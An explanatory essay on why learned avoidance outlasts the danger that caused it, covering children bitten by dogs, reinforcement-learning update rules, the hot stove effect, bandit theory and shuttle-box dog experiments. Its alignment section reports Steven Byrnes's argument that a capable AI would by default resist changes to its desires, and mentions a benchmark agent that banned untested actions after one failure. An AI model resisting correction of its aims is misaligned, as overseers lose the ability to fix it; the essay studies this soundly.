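# Why learned avoidance can outlast the danger that caused it, in animals, people and AI systems

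## How a learner can fail to notice that a danger has passed

Animals, people and computer programs that learn from experience tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. But a learner that avoids something gets no further experience of it, and so may keep away long after the danger has gone. Psychologists know this effect mainly from studying anxiety. Computer scientists see it in programs that learn by trial and error, including the large language models behind AI chatbots.

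Suppose a dog bites a six-year-old girl, and from then on she crosses the road whenever she sees a dog. Most dogs in her town are friendly, but she never gets close enough to find out, and at sixteen she still crosses the road. Westgarth, Provazza and colleagues (2024) gathered 23 studies with 1,894 participants in *Review of psychological effects of dog bites in children*. They found that avoidance of dogs was among the most common consequences of a bite, along with nightmares and post-traumatic stress disorder. Some of the studies reported symptoms more than a year later. Nobody can say precisely how common these effects are, because eight of the 23 studies describe four children or fewer, and the share with post-traumatic stress disorder ranged from 12 of 22 children in one study to 19 of 358 in another. Such studies also don't establish that avoidance keeps the fear going, which would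 take a model or an experiment.

### Learning by trial and error

The girl's rule, "if there is a dog, keep away", is a heuristic: a learned rule of thumb that links a kind of situation to a response, without fresh calculation each time. Researchers who model learning put the same behaviour into numbers. Her policy is the set of probabilities with which she chooses each action in a given situation, say a 99% chance of crossing the road and a 1% chance of walking up to the dog. Behind the policy lies a value estimate for each action, which is her current guess of how good its result will be. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, set out the standard rule by which such estimates change. For a single encounter with no later consequences it comes down to this:

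new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one new result moves the estimate. In an invented example, a bite scores −10, a friendly meeting +1 and keeping away 0. The girl's estimate for approaching dogs starts at 0, and her learning rate is 0.5. The bite lowers her estimate to −5. Three friendly meetings would raise it to −2, then −0.5, then +0.25, making approaching look better than keeping away. Without those meetings, it stays at −5 because the rule has no term for time.

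She can get these meetings only by exploring, which means choosing an action that does not look best now and learning from it. Many models include some exploration through a formula called softmax, which makes better-looking actions more likely but still allows worse-looking ones now and then. With the formula's "temperature" set to 1, a standard value, and the estimates above, she would approach about one dog in 150. If all the dogs are friendly, her first good meeting takes about 150 encounters on average, and the next two take only about eleven more in total.

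Each time the girl crosses the road, she doesn't see the forgone outcome, the result an action would have had if she had chosen it. Some learners do see their forgone outcomes. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts an investor, who can read the next day's price of every stock, bought or not, with an algorithm that assigns medical treatments and observes only the outcome of the treatment it applied. Unlike the investor, the girl can get stuck for lack of evidence.

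A neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, stores what it has learned in many numbers called weights. Gradient training adjusts these weights in small steps to improve a score. If a network in the girl's place trained only on encounters it had chosen, its training data would include almost no friendly dogs, so almost no training step would favour approaching one.

### Persistence that is a mistake, and persistence that is not

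Lock-in occurs when a learned behaviour persists after a change has made another behaviour better, and normal operation does not correct it. The girl's avoidance of dogs is an example if the dogs around her have become safe, she would be better off approaching some of them, and her everyday experience never corrects the avoidance.

Two harmless kinds of persistence can look like lock-in from the outside. A heuristic may last because it still works. If the dog that bit the girl still guards the same farmyard, she should keep out of it. Caution can also be worthwhile when the danger is rare but serious. Biologists call this the smoke detector principle, because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. If crossing the road is 1 unit of trouble for the girl and a bite would be 1,000, crossing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bite is above one in a thousand. At odds just above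 that, nearly all her detours will be needless. The test for lock-in is therefore whether she would behave differently if she knew the present risk, since a count of needless detours cannot establish it.

Caution that is beneficial on average can still leave some individuals badly wrong. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) shows this with a model of a fox that comes across burrows one at a time. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, which gains the fox 1, or a badger, which loses it 1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good surroundings and three quarters in bad ones. The fox starts out treating good and bad surroundings as equally likely, and it learns only by digging. Each badger it finds triples the odds that the surroundings are bad, and each rabbit cuts those odds to a third.

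Meacham and Bergstrom computed the best strategy for a fox with a 5% chance of dying at each step. The fox digs again after a single badger, when it is 75% sure that its surroundings are bad, and gives up for good once badgers lead rabbits by two, when it is 90% sure. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in good surroundings wrongly took them to be bad. That is the chance that badgers ever get two ahead in good surroundings, which is one third squared, or one in nine. Only 0.2% made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon meets badgers. Any more hopeful rule would have earned the foxes less on average. Strictly speaking, this is not lock-in, since the surroundings never changed and the foxes were misled by bad luck. But if the badgers moved out after a fox had given up, that fox would have no way of learning it either.

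Engineers sometimes want this kind of persistence. Mahajan and Seymour describe some robot controllers that keep values learned from punishment separate from those learned from reward, so that no later reward, however large, can overwrite a fear memory. They also note that inherited fears protect an animal early in life but become harmful if they fail to update when its environment becomes safer.

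### Four ways of being stuck

A learner can keep avoiding a past danger for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. The main test is to confront the learner with evidence that the danger has passed, by making it experience what it avoids, and see whether its behaviour changes.

The girl's problem, so far, is missing evidence, because her own choices keep her from observing the change. The resulting bias, in which bad impressions outlast good ones, is called the hot stove effect. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how language-model agents learn unfamiliar games, contains a similar case. An agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. Its instructions for a later round then prohibited any fusion of the two higher tiers, including combinations it had never tested. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over five rounds. The agent did not try another fusion, so it is unknown whether one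 would have raised the score. If a learner lacks only evidence, a few forced trials should change its behaviour about as fast as it learns anything else.

With discounted evidence, the learner meets the evidence but interprets it through its old expectation, so the belief hardly changes. A spaniel runs up to the girl, sniffs her shoes and trots off, and she tells her parents that it nearly bit her. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018), a paper on the mathematics of therapy, gives a reason to think that growing anxiety involves more than missing evidence. Nobody avoids dogs perfectly, and the girl should learn a little about safety each time she encounters one unexpectedly and isn't bitten, while she learns nothing either way from a successful avoidance. Her fear should therefore shrink, if slowly. The paper states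 that this argument assumes the learner consistently allows some chance that what it experienced had a harmless cause. If the girl doesn't, she learns nothing from these encounters. The essayist Scott Alexander calls an expectation strong enough to block its own correction in this way a trapped prior. The sign to look for is that her forced meetings with dogs go well and her opinion of them doesn't change, although she learns normally about everything else.

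A learner can both lack evidence and discount the evidence it has. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments, each with about 300 people, who drew balls from two bags with identical contents. A rigged run of opening draws made one bag look better. After 84 free draws, this false impression had faded when the stakes were gains, but it survived when the stakes were losses and losses were rare. In that condition, participants at first perceived a gap of about 9 percentage points between the bags, and at the end they still perceived a gap of 7. Yet they had taken about 40% of their draws from the bag they thought worse, so on average they had plenty of evidence about it. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people credited their choice of bag whenever they escaped a loss. The averages may also include some participants who rarely drew from the worse-looking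 bag.

A different problem is reduced capacity to learn, in which evidence reaches the learner but the learner has become less able to change in response to any data. With a learning rate near zero in the updating rule above, the girl could meet a thousand friendly dogs and her estimate would stay close to −5. Accents are the closest everyday example. A man who emigrates at forty hears the local accent all day and may well want to acquire it, but he keeps his own. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), counts childhood accents among the few habits that get stuck. In neural networks, researchers call this kind of decline after long training plasticity loss. One way to detect reduced capacity is to give the learner something new to learn, about which it has no prior belief. A learner that only discounts evidence about dogs will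 manage, while one with reduced capacity will struggle. The new task has to be of a similar kind, though, because an emigrant who keeps his old accent can still easily learn the local street map.

Deliberately avoiding change requires foresight, because the learner must expect that an experience would alter its aims and avoid it for that reason. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of his own refusal to try cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. His value estimate need not be wrong, since he may be right that he would come to enjoy smoking. Forced evidence would change his behaviour, as it would the girl's, so the test's result cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in how the learner responds to information beforehand. If the girl learns from a trustworthy source that the dogs are friendly, she has a reason to approach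 them. Learning that cigarettes are pleasant gives Byrnes no reason to smoke, though a guarantee that one cigarette would leave his desires unchanged might.

### Forcing the evidence in practice

Treatment for phobias comes close to a forced-evidence test in people. In *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*, Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 268 children aged 7 to 16 with phobias, 21% of which were of dogs, to one of two treatments. One was a single session of up to three hours in which the child moved step by step towards the feared thing, staying at each step until the fear had at least halved. The other was ordinary weekly therapy. Before treatment, the typical child managed 3 of 10 steps towards the feared thing. Six months after randomisation, the average was 7.4 steps in the single-session group and 7.1 in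 the weekly therapy group.

By the same date, 73% of the children assessed in each group still had a diagnosable phobia. Part of the reason is that 31% of the single-session group never attended treatment, but 66% of those who followed it as planned still had a phobia. The children's behaviour seems to have changed more than their fear, which is hard to explain by missing evidence alone. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with time. The children also agreed to approach what they feared in small steps with a therapist's help, which is gentler than having the evidence forced on them.

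With software, an experimenter can randomise the actions. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) did this with an agent that decided on refunds from stored estimates of risk. When the estimates were out of date, using outcomes from randomly chosen actions cut the agent's losses by 38.5%, or 1.077 points per episode. When the estimates were right, the same procedure increased losses by 0.026 points per episode. If these figures hold, random exploration reduces average losses when the estimates are out of date in more than about one case in 42. A wrong refund decision does little harm, and the threshold would be higher if a wrong action could injure someone.

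Forcing an action may also change how the learner weighs its result. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) tested language models on choices between slot machines, with earlier results supplied in the prompt. The models weighed good and bad surprises unequally after free choices but equally after forced ones. A learner that corrects itself under a forced test might therefore learn less from the same outcome if it had chosen the action freely. Clear improvement under forced evidence still rules out a general loss of the ability to learn. A failure to improve is harder to interpret and requires the comparison with a new task.

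### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers train language models in stages and count on later stages to correct faults left by earlier ones. If early training can entrench a behaviour, later correction may fail, especially where it depends on the model producing the better behaviour on its own. The same persistence could protect a good disposition from later training that would spoil it.

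Byrnes considers both continuing and halting training in a hypothetical "brain-like" AI. He argues that continued training pulls the system's desires ever closer to whatever its reward function scores highly, including loopholes, so halting some of that training is a possible defence. But the surviving aims would then depend on which ones the system acquired first, and perhaps on the random numbers used to start its training. Byrnes worries more that a frozen aim such as "human flourishing" would come to mean something strange in circumstances that nobody foresaw. He also expects a capable system to resist changes to its desires by default, much as a campaigner halfway through a nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that brought contentment with the world as it is. He grants that there are exceptions, since people often welcome changes in what they want. His arguments are theoretical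 and don't include experiments on trained systems.

The comparison with human development comes from writers such as Byrnes, Alexander and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose series of posts on fear as a motive begins with *From fear to excitement* (2023). They disagree about how common lock-in is. Ngo thinks fear drives much of adult life, while Byrnes thinks getting stuck is the exception, because new towns, jobs and partners keep "shaking the jar".

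## A simulated learner that stops choosing an option after bad results

The simplest learner that can get stuck takes a few lines of code. At every step it chooses between a safe option, which always pays 0, and a risky one, which pays −1 for a while and then changes for good and pays +1. Nothing announces the change. The learner keeps one value estimate, Q, for the risky option, starting at 0. Whenever it tries that option and gets a result r, it applies the same updating rule as the girl with the dogs:

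Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old Q, and α is the learning rate, set here to 0.1. The example is invented, and its figures are calculated from the rule.

Suppose the learner has to choose the risky option for its first ten trials, as a new employee might, and all ten fall in the bad period. Its estimate falls to −0.1 after the first trial, −0.19 after the second and about −0.65 after the tenth. Then the option turns good. Each +1 closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and +1, so five more trials would raise the estimate to −0.49, −0.34, −0.20, −0.08 and +0.02. Five good results would be enough to undo ten bad ones because the further a result is from the estimate, the more it changes the estimate.

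A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the higher estimate, gets none of those five results, so its estimate of the avoided option stays at −0.65 however long the program runs. If it had been free to choose from the start, it would have stopped choosing that option after the first of the ten bad trials, when the estimate was −0.1. A single good result would then have raised the estimate to +0.01, but the learner would never have tried the option again.

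A learner that picks at random on 5% of steps does better. Half of its random picks fall on the risky option, so it tries that option about once in 40 steps and needs about 200 steps to collect five good results. One run in eight takes more than 300. While the option is still bad, these random picks make the learner lose about 2.5 per hundred steps.

Softmax, the formula that makes worse-looking actions rarer, can be even slower. With its temperature set to 0.1, the learner first returns to the risky option after about 675 steps on average and recovers after about 850. The lower its estimate of an option, the longer it takes to get the first evidence against that estimate. Posen and Levinthal (2012) point out in *Chasing a Moving Target* that picking at random has the opposite fault, because a learner with many options is as likely to explore the worst of them as the second best. Reinforcement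 training of language models, which can adjust the probabilities of actions directly, also has a version of the problem.

A learner that sees the outcomes of options it didn't take can update its estimate of the risky option while taking the safe one, and it recovers in five steps. The greedy learner also recovers in five steps if an experimenter makes it take the risky option five times. All these learners handle evidence in the same way and differ only in how soon they get it.

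### The hot stove effect

In the reverse case, the risky option pays +1 for ten trials and −1 from then on. The greedy learner's estimate is +0.65 when the payoff changes. It keeps choosing the option for five more trials, losing each time, and then stops. In the original example, the learner never went back to the risky option after it improved.

Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Le Mens and colleagues (2019) explain that the name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards stayed off cold ones too.

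Bad luck can produce the effect even if the option never changes. Suppose the risky option gives a reward of +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin, so its average value is 0, the same as the safe option's. A greedy learner starts with the risky option and stays until its estimate falls below 0. Half of all such learners lose the first toss and quit. Half of the rest lose the second and also quit, because the latest result counts for slightly more than the one before. After six tosses, 84% have quit. Eventually they all do, because seven losses in a row push even the highest possible estimate below 0, and such a run is bound to occur.

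These learners appear risk-averse, although nothing in the program penalises risk. This depends on how the gamble's payoffs are distributed. If the risky option gives +1 nine times in ten and −9 once in ten, its average is still 0, but 59% of learners get through their first five trials without a loss, so most of them look risk-seeking at first. In the coin-toss case, the bias disappears if learners also see the results of the option they did not choose, because they keep updating their estimate of the risky option after leaving it, and return to it about as often as they leave.

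Denrell and March proposed this kind of explanation for the caution of people and organisations, which others had attributed to traits such as dislike of uncertainty. Their models included a learner that chooses between two options and moves its beliefs part of the way towards each new result. They found a bias against both risky and novel options. Competitive selection, which multiplies whatever has succeeded so far, produced the same bias.

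Denrell and March also found that worse learning weakens the bias. When the learner adapts more slowly, chooses less precisely or remembers less reliably, it takes up risky and new activities more often. For example, under the rule above, a learner that starts with an estimate of +0.5 gives up after one loss if its learning rate is 0.5, but only after four in a row if the rate is 0.1. But they note that a slower learner also stays longer with options that really are poor.

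The effect may extend well beyond gambles. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, reviews studies that use it to explain risk aversion and mistrust. For example, someone who wrongly believes strangers are dishonest avoids dealing with them and so never learns otherwise. Psychologists have also produced avoidance that prevents its own correction in laboratory experiments with dogs and people.

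### Trying a disliked option less often

Complete avoidance is an extreme case. A firm that has had poor experience with graduates of one university may still hire a few when it cannot fill its posts from another. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that on average these few hires do not fully correct the firm's opinion.

In his main example, the payoffs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more; otherwise it takes one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen, weighting them equally. The final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative, although the true value is 0.

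The reason is that later samples dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more payoffs worth 0 on average bring the expected final figure down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, a single extra payoff brings it only to −2/3. Good and bad first impressions of the same size are equally likely, so the errors don't cancel. When the dividing line is at the true value, the average error comes to

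−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, k the size of the first sample, and h and l the number of further samples after a good and a bad start. The error grows in proportion to σ, so noisy options suffer most. With the other numbers as in the example, a learner that takes no further samples after a bad start has an average error of −0.235. One extra sample reduces this to −0.141, and five reduce it to −0.034. A modest minimum of further trials therefore removes most of the bias.

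Denrell shows that the error goes in the same direction whenever a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample, even without the bell curve or the sample sizes used here. The result also holds for the updating rule used here if the learner's starting estimate is correct. A learner that investigates more after a bad impression, as a safety inspector might, ends up with estimates that are too favourable on average. In either case the error shrinks as samples accumulate, but only if the option stays the same, because a change makes the older samples misleading.

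### Why careful reasoning does not remove the trap

The learners described so far are crude, and the one that takes averages ignores how few samples its low estimates are based on. A Bayesian learner accounts for the number of samples. It starts with probabilities for how good an option might be and revises them by the laws of probability, so a belief based on three payoffs stays closer to its starting point than one based on twelve.

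Denrell gave these rational learners options whose true values were drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As before, each learner saw two payoffs first and then either ten more or one more. The final beliefs were exactly right on average, as they had to be, because a rational learner cannot expect further evidence to move its belief in a predictable direction. Yet 53.4% of the learners ended up believing that their option was worth less than 0, and 57.7% did when the payoffs were noisier, even though they all knew that only half of the options were worth less than 0. The optimists were fewer, but they had more data and so held more extreme beliefs, which balanced the average.

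A rational learner may also decide that the truth isn't worth finding out. Economists study this with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a player learns about a machine only by playing it. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the idea to a shop that does not know how many customers will buy at each price. He proved that even a shop that experiments optimally may never learn the true demand. Similarly, Meacham and Bergstrom's fox may never learn the truth once it gives up digging.

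Suppose the risky option pays either +1 every time or −1 every time, so one trial shows which kind it is. The learner has a 5% chance of dying after each step, so it can expect 20 steps on average, including the current one. If it thinks the option has a 4% chance of being good, the expected gain from trying it is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.96, so it should not try. If the 4% estimate is accurate, one such learner in 25 will turn down a good option for life without having made a mistake. If the learner's expected life were long enough, it should try the option.

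Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, found a subtler trap, in which the seller avoids nothing and gets new data from every customer. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is true. The chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p on the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the second, so at a price of 1 both give a chance of one half. Suppose the seller always sets the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, and comes to consider the second curve twice as likely as the first. The best price is then 1. Whether or not the customer buys, the result is equally likely under both curves, so the seller's belief doesn't change and the price stays at 1. The seller loses about 8% of the revenue it could expect if the first curve is true and about 6% if the second is.

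According to Harrison and colleagues, this short-sighted policy often stops learning too early. They describe two modified versions for which the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many customers arrive. These versions work by choosing prices at which the two curves clearly differ. So for any stuck learner, the number of observations matters less than whether those observations would look different if the learner's belief were wrong.

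Refusals can also make later choices harder to judge. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, Meyer and Zwiebel (2007) model an employer who decides each period whether to keep a new recruit. Keeping a recruit gives the employer a comparison that helps assess the next one, while dismissing a recruit discards the accumulated comparisons. Under a wide range of conditions, an employer following the best policy is more likely to keep the next recruit after keeping recent ones, even though the recruits' abilities are unrelated. Two identical firms can therefore appear to have different standards.

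### When another test is worth its cost

If a danger may have passed, a learner has to decide how often to check. Suppose the danger ends with probability 0.01 at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. The learner loses 10 points for a test while the danger lasts and nothing for a test afterwards, and it loses 1 point for each step of needless avoidance. A single test reliably shows whether the danger is over.

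A learner that tests every n steps will make about 100/n tests while the danger lasts, at a cost of 1,000/n. Once the danger has ended, it will wait about n/2 steps on average for the next test. The total is about

1,000/n + n/2

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at n = √2,000 (about 45 steps), where the sum is also about 45. An exact calculation gives a best interval of 42 steps and a sum of 41. The exact interval matters little, because any interval between 30 and 60 steps gives a sum less than 10% above the minimum.

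The timing of the tests matters more. A learner that tests at random, once in 40 steps on average, loses about 65, while one that tests every 40 steps loses about 41. Both make a similar number of harmful tests, but random gaps are sometimes very long, and the danger is more likely to end during a long gap than a short one. After the danger ends, the random learner therefore takes an average of 40 steps to test again, instead of about 20. This is a disadvantage of the 5% rule, though the rule is simple.

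If a test loses the learner 1,000, the best interval is about 260 steps, by which time there is a 93% chance that the danger has ended. The same formula gives √200,000, or about 447 steps, which is too long because the formula assumes many tests during the danger, and here the danger will usually be over before the first. A test that loses a hundred times as much should therefore still happen about a sixth as often.

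If each test carries a penalty of 1,000, a learner with fewer than about 340 steps left should never test, because it has too little time to benefit from what it might discover. With a penalty of 10, the limit is about 60 steps. A test that might kill the learner is worse than any of these, so an old animal that keeps away from a place where it was once nearly caught may be making the right choice.

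Frequent change can also weaken the case for testing. If the danger returns, on average, five steps after it lifts, the option is safe only one step in 21. For every test that finds the option safe and gains about 5, another 20 find it dangerous and lose 10 each. Posen and Levinthal make this argument about organisations, saying that change makes old knowledge less valuable but also shortens the useful life of new knowledge gained by exploring. In their simulations, a changing environment sometimes called for less exploration. LiCalzi and Marchiori objected that the simulated organisations kept learning from outdated evidence. They let the organisations discard it and found that some of the conclusions needed qualifying.

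### Exploring when payoffs keep changing

The calculations above assume that the learner can use the true probability that the danger will end. Programmers seldom know that probability, so they use more general methods to make the learner explore.

The learner can also be made optimistic about options it has rarely tried. It adds a bonus to each option's estimate, larger when the estimate rests on fewer trials, and picks the option with the highest total. Under certain assumptions, the best possible strategy works this way. It uses the Gittins index, which Posen and Levinthal describe as raising an option's expected payoff to reflect what the learner could gain by resolving uncertainty about that option. The index is usually too hard to compute, so simpler bonuses are used instead. A common one is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of steps so far and n is the number of times the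 option has been tried.

Suppose the learner in the running example uses plain averages and adds a bonus only to the risky option, because the safe option's payoff is known. After ten bad trials the risky option's average is −1, and the bonus first exceeds 1 at step 149, when the learner tries the option again. If the option has turned good by then, the learner stays with it. If not, it tries again at steps 245, 404 and 666, with each wait about 1.65 times the one before. Spacing out the trials this way makes sense if payoffs never change, but an option that turns good after step 10,000 can go unnoticed for thousands of steps.

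For this reason programmers combine optimism with forgetting. Under the updating rule, each new result from an option reduces the weight of that option's older results by a tenth, so an option that the learner avoids keeps its old estimate forever. Forgetting helps only if it continues when there are no new results. A learner might use only the last few hundred steps, give results less weight as they age, or wipe its memory at fixed intervals. With each method, the learner loses evidence against the avoided option, so the option's bonus grows until the learner tries it again. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that all three methods can achieve the best possible rate of loss when payoffs drift.

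That best rate comes from Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. They measure performance by regret, the gap between what a learner earns and what it would have earned by taking the best option at every step. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A "variation budget" V limits how much the options' average payoffs can move in total. A rise from 0 to 1 in an option's average payoff uses up a budget of 1, whether it happens in one step or gradually.

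When payoffs are fixed, good methods keep regret over T steps to the order of √T. With K options and a budget of V, Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better than the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Ignoring constant factors, the learner's total loss over a million steps is about 1,000 in a fixed world and about 10,000 in a drifting one. The loss per step still shrinks towards zero over time, unless the total drift allowed grows in proportion to time.

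In the proof, an opponent divides T steps into blocks of D steps. In each block, one option is better than the rest by a margin of about 1/√D, and the opponent picks that option afresh each time. A margin this small takes about D steps to detect, so the learner can't reliably find the better option before the block ends, and it loses about √D per block. The total loss over T/D blocks is about T/√D. Shorter blocks would increase the loss, but they require more and larger changes. With a fixed limit on the total change, the shortest blocks the opponent can use are about T^(2/3) steps long, which gives a loss of the order of T^(2/3).

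The running example is easy by this standard because it contains one large change. Besbes and colleagues cite earlier methods that keep regret to the order of √T when the best option changes only a limited number of times. Many small changes are harder to handle because each is over before the learner can be sure it happened.

The paper's method comes close to the limit by restarting on a schedule. Within each block of steps, it shifts its choices towards options that have given high rewards, but still makes some choices at random. At the end of the block, it discards everything it has learned. For two options, 5,000 steps and a budget of 3, the paper's formula gives a restart about every 157 steps, with roughly 7% of choices made at random. In simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew as time to the power of 0.70, close to the predicted two-thirds.

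The schedule depends on V, which a real-world learner doesn't know. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) addresses this with a "bandit-over-bandit" method, in which a second learner tries different memory lengths for the first. In a test where the total variation grew with time, this did much better than a fixed rule for choosing how much to remember. Wei and Srivastava extend their guarantees to payoffs that are occasionally extreme. But none of this theory covers cases where trying an option could destroy the learner, because the learner in these models always survives to choose again.

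*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of organisations, also found evidence that deliberate exploration is overrated. Its simulated learners had 100 options and 100 periods. They did best with a low learning rate of 0.1 and purely greedy choice, earning about 21% less than they would have by always taking the best option. With the same learning rate and a lot of exploration, they earned 44% less. When payoffs changed at random, greedy choice remained best, and learners gained only slightly from updating faster.

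The greedy learner in that study could switch options, unlike the one that never recovers, because its options gave unpredictable rewards. A run of bad results could push its estimate of the current favourite below its estimates of the others, so it would try another. A slow learner switched only after a long run of bad results, which kept it from abandoning good options too soon. In the running example, the safe option gives a reward of 0 every time. A greedy learner leaves an option only when the results are worse than it expected, so it can stay with the safe option indefinitely.

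## Laboratory tests of avoidance in dogs and people

Dogs can behave much like the greedy learner that settles on a safe option for good. In papers from 1953 and 1954, the psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne described dogs that kept acting to avoid an electric shock after the experimenters had switched it off.

Each dog stood in a shuttle box, a cage with two compartments separated by a barrier that the dog could jump. A warning signal came on (in one experiment, the lights changed and a gate lifted). Seconds later a strong shock ran through the floor, and the dog jumped the barrier to escape. After some trials the dog began to jump at the signal, before the shock started, and so received no more shocks. The experimenters then turned the shock off permanently. A dog that stayed put would have found within seconds that no shock came, but *Avoidance learning* (2015), a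 review of the theories, reports that the dogs kept jumping long afterwards.

Other learned reactions fade much sooner. Psychologists use the term extinction for the weakening of a learned response when the outcome that taught it no longer follows. *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior* (Wyrwicka, 1980) compares such reactions with avoidance. A dog that has learned to lift its leg at a signal for a shock it cannot prevent stops within a few sessions once the shocks end. A dog that salivates at a signal for food stops after several trials without food. Whatever they do, these dogs notice that the outcome has stopped. But when animals could prevent a strong shock that came a few seconds after the signal, their avoidance stayed stable for months.

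Solomon and his colleagues also tried punishing the jump by shocking the dogs on the side where they landed, but many of the dogs jumped faster.

### Fear fades but the jumping continues

The main explanation at the time was the psychologist O. H. Mowrer's two-factor theory. The two factors are fear and relief. The dog learns to fear the signal because it comes before the shock. Jumping ends the signal, and the relief from fear rewards the jump just as food would. Mowrer and a colleague had found that animals learn to avoid a shock more easily if their response also turns off the signal. The theory can also explain why punishment failed, since a shock on landing makes the dog more afraid, and the dog jumps when it is afraid.

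The theory does not easily explain why the dogs kept jumping for months. Once the shock was turned off, the signal was never followed by a shock, so the fear should have extinguished like any other learned reaction. Without fear, jumping would bring no relief to reward it, so the dogs should have slowed down and stopped.

Solomon and Wynne proposed two amendments. The first was that a practised dog jumps before fear has time to develop. Because the dog never sits through the signal afraid and unharmed, its fear stays intact and can return if the dog hesitates. They called this the conservation of anxiety. The second was that some learned fear never fully goes away. They based this on earlier work by W. Horsley Gantt, whose dogs' hearts still reacted to a signal months or even years after the last shock.

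Later measurements suggest that the fear does fade, at least in part. Solomon noticed that his dogs "learn to relax" when the signal comes on. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes how Kamin and others tested this in 1963. They taught rats to work for food, then to avoid a shock in a shuttle box for 1, 3, 9 or 27 trials, and then played the warning signal while the rats worked for food again. A frightened rat stops working, so the length of the interruption measures the fear. The signal interrupted the rats' work less after 27 trials of avoidance than after shorter training. The paper's own recordings fit this result, because during successful avoidance the warning signal began to trigger a rise in dopamine, a chemical the brain releases when it expects something good.

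But the fear may not disappear. Wyrwicka cites an experiment in which an animal's heart sped up at every signal and returned to normal once the animal had responded and the signal had stopped. Relief from even a little fear might be enough to keep the habit going. *Avoidance learning* treats the dogs as a stronger objection to Mowrer's theory, because they kept jumping after hearing the signal many times without a shock, which usually removes fear. But this assumes that the dogs lost their fear without measuring it, and a dog that jumps each time hardly gets the exposure that usually removes fear. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, mentions two other difficulties for the theory: animals learn to avoid shocks that have no warning signal, and how strongly an animal avoids has little to do with how frightened it looks.

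### Two ways to explain avoidance without fear

In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed an expectancy account of avoidance, in which the dog expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. Each jump confirms the first expectation but doesn't test the second, so the dog, like the greedy learner, can hold a false expectation indefinitely after the shocks have stopped. On this account, the dog need not feel afraid, because it expects to jump and therefore to be safe. Similarly, someone who looks both ways before crossing a road isn't usually frightened of cars.

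A simple program can produce the same behaviour without any belief about what would happen if it stayed. The design, called an actor-critic, has two parts. The critic estimates how good or bad the current situation is. The actor keeps a preference for each action and raises that preference whenever the action's result is better than the critic predicted.

In an invented example, shocks have brought the critic's estimate of the signal's value to −8, and the actor has no preference yet between jumping and staying. Both parts have a learning rate of 0.5. The first jump leads to safety, worth 0, which is 8 better than predicted, so the critic's estimate rises to −4 and the actor's preference for jumping rises to 4. These values are −2 and 6 after the second jump, −0.5 and 7.5 after the fourth, and approach 0 and 8 with further jumps. By then the critic predicts nothing bad when the signal comes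 on, which is the program's equivalent of a relaxed dog. But the preference for jumping doesn't fall, because no jump is ever worse than predicted. With a preference near 8 and a softmax temperature of 1, the program stays put about once in 3,000 signals.

These accounts differ on what should happen when a well-trained dog can't jump. On the expectancy account, the dog expects a shock, doesn't get one, and should learn from the surprise. The actor-critic program predicts 0 and gets 0, so it learns nothing and will jump again as soon as it can. If the program had been held back before its first jump, staying unharmed would have been 8 better than predicted, and it would have begun to prefer staying. So blocking the jump weakens the program's avoidance only if the program still predicts some harm.

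### Blocking the jump

Solomon and his colleagues ran this test by putting a sheet of glass between the compartments. Psychologists call this method response prevention. It is close to the forced-evidence test because the animal has to sit through the signal and find out what follows. According to Wyrwicka, the dogs stopped trying to jump while the glass was there but jumped when it was gone.

In 1966 M. Baum had more success by keeping animals for a few minutes on a grid floor where they had earlier received shocks, this time with the shock off. Their avoidance then faded rapidly. A later researcher found that the method worked reliably only when combined with electrical brain stimulation that made the animal do something incompatible with avoiding.

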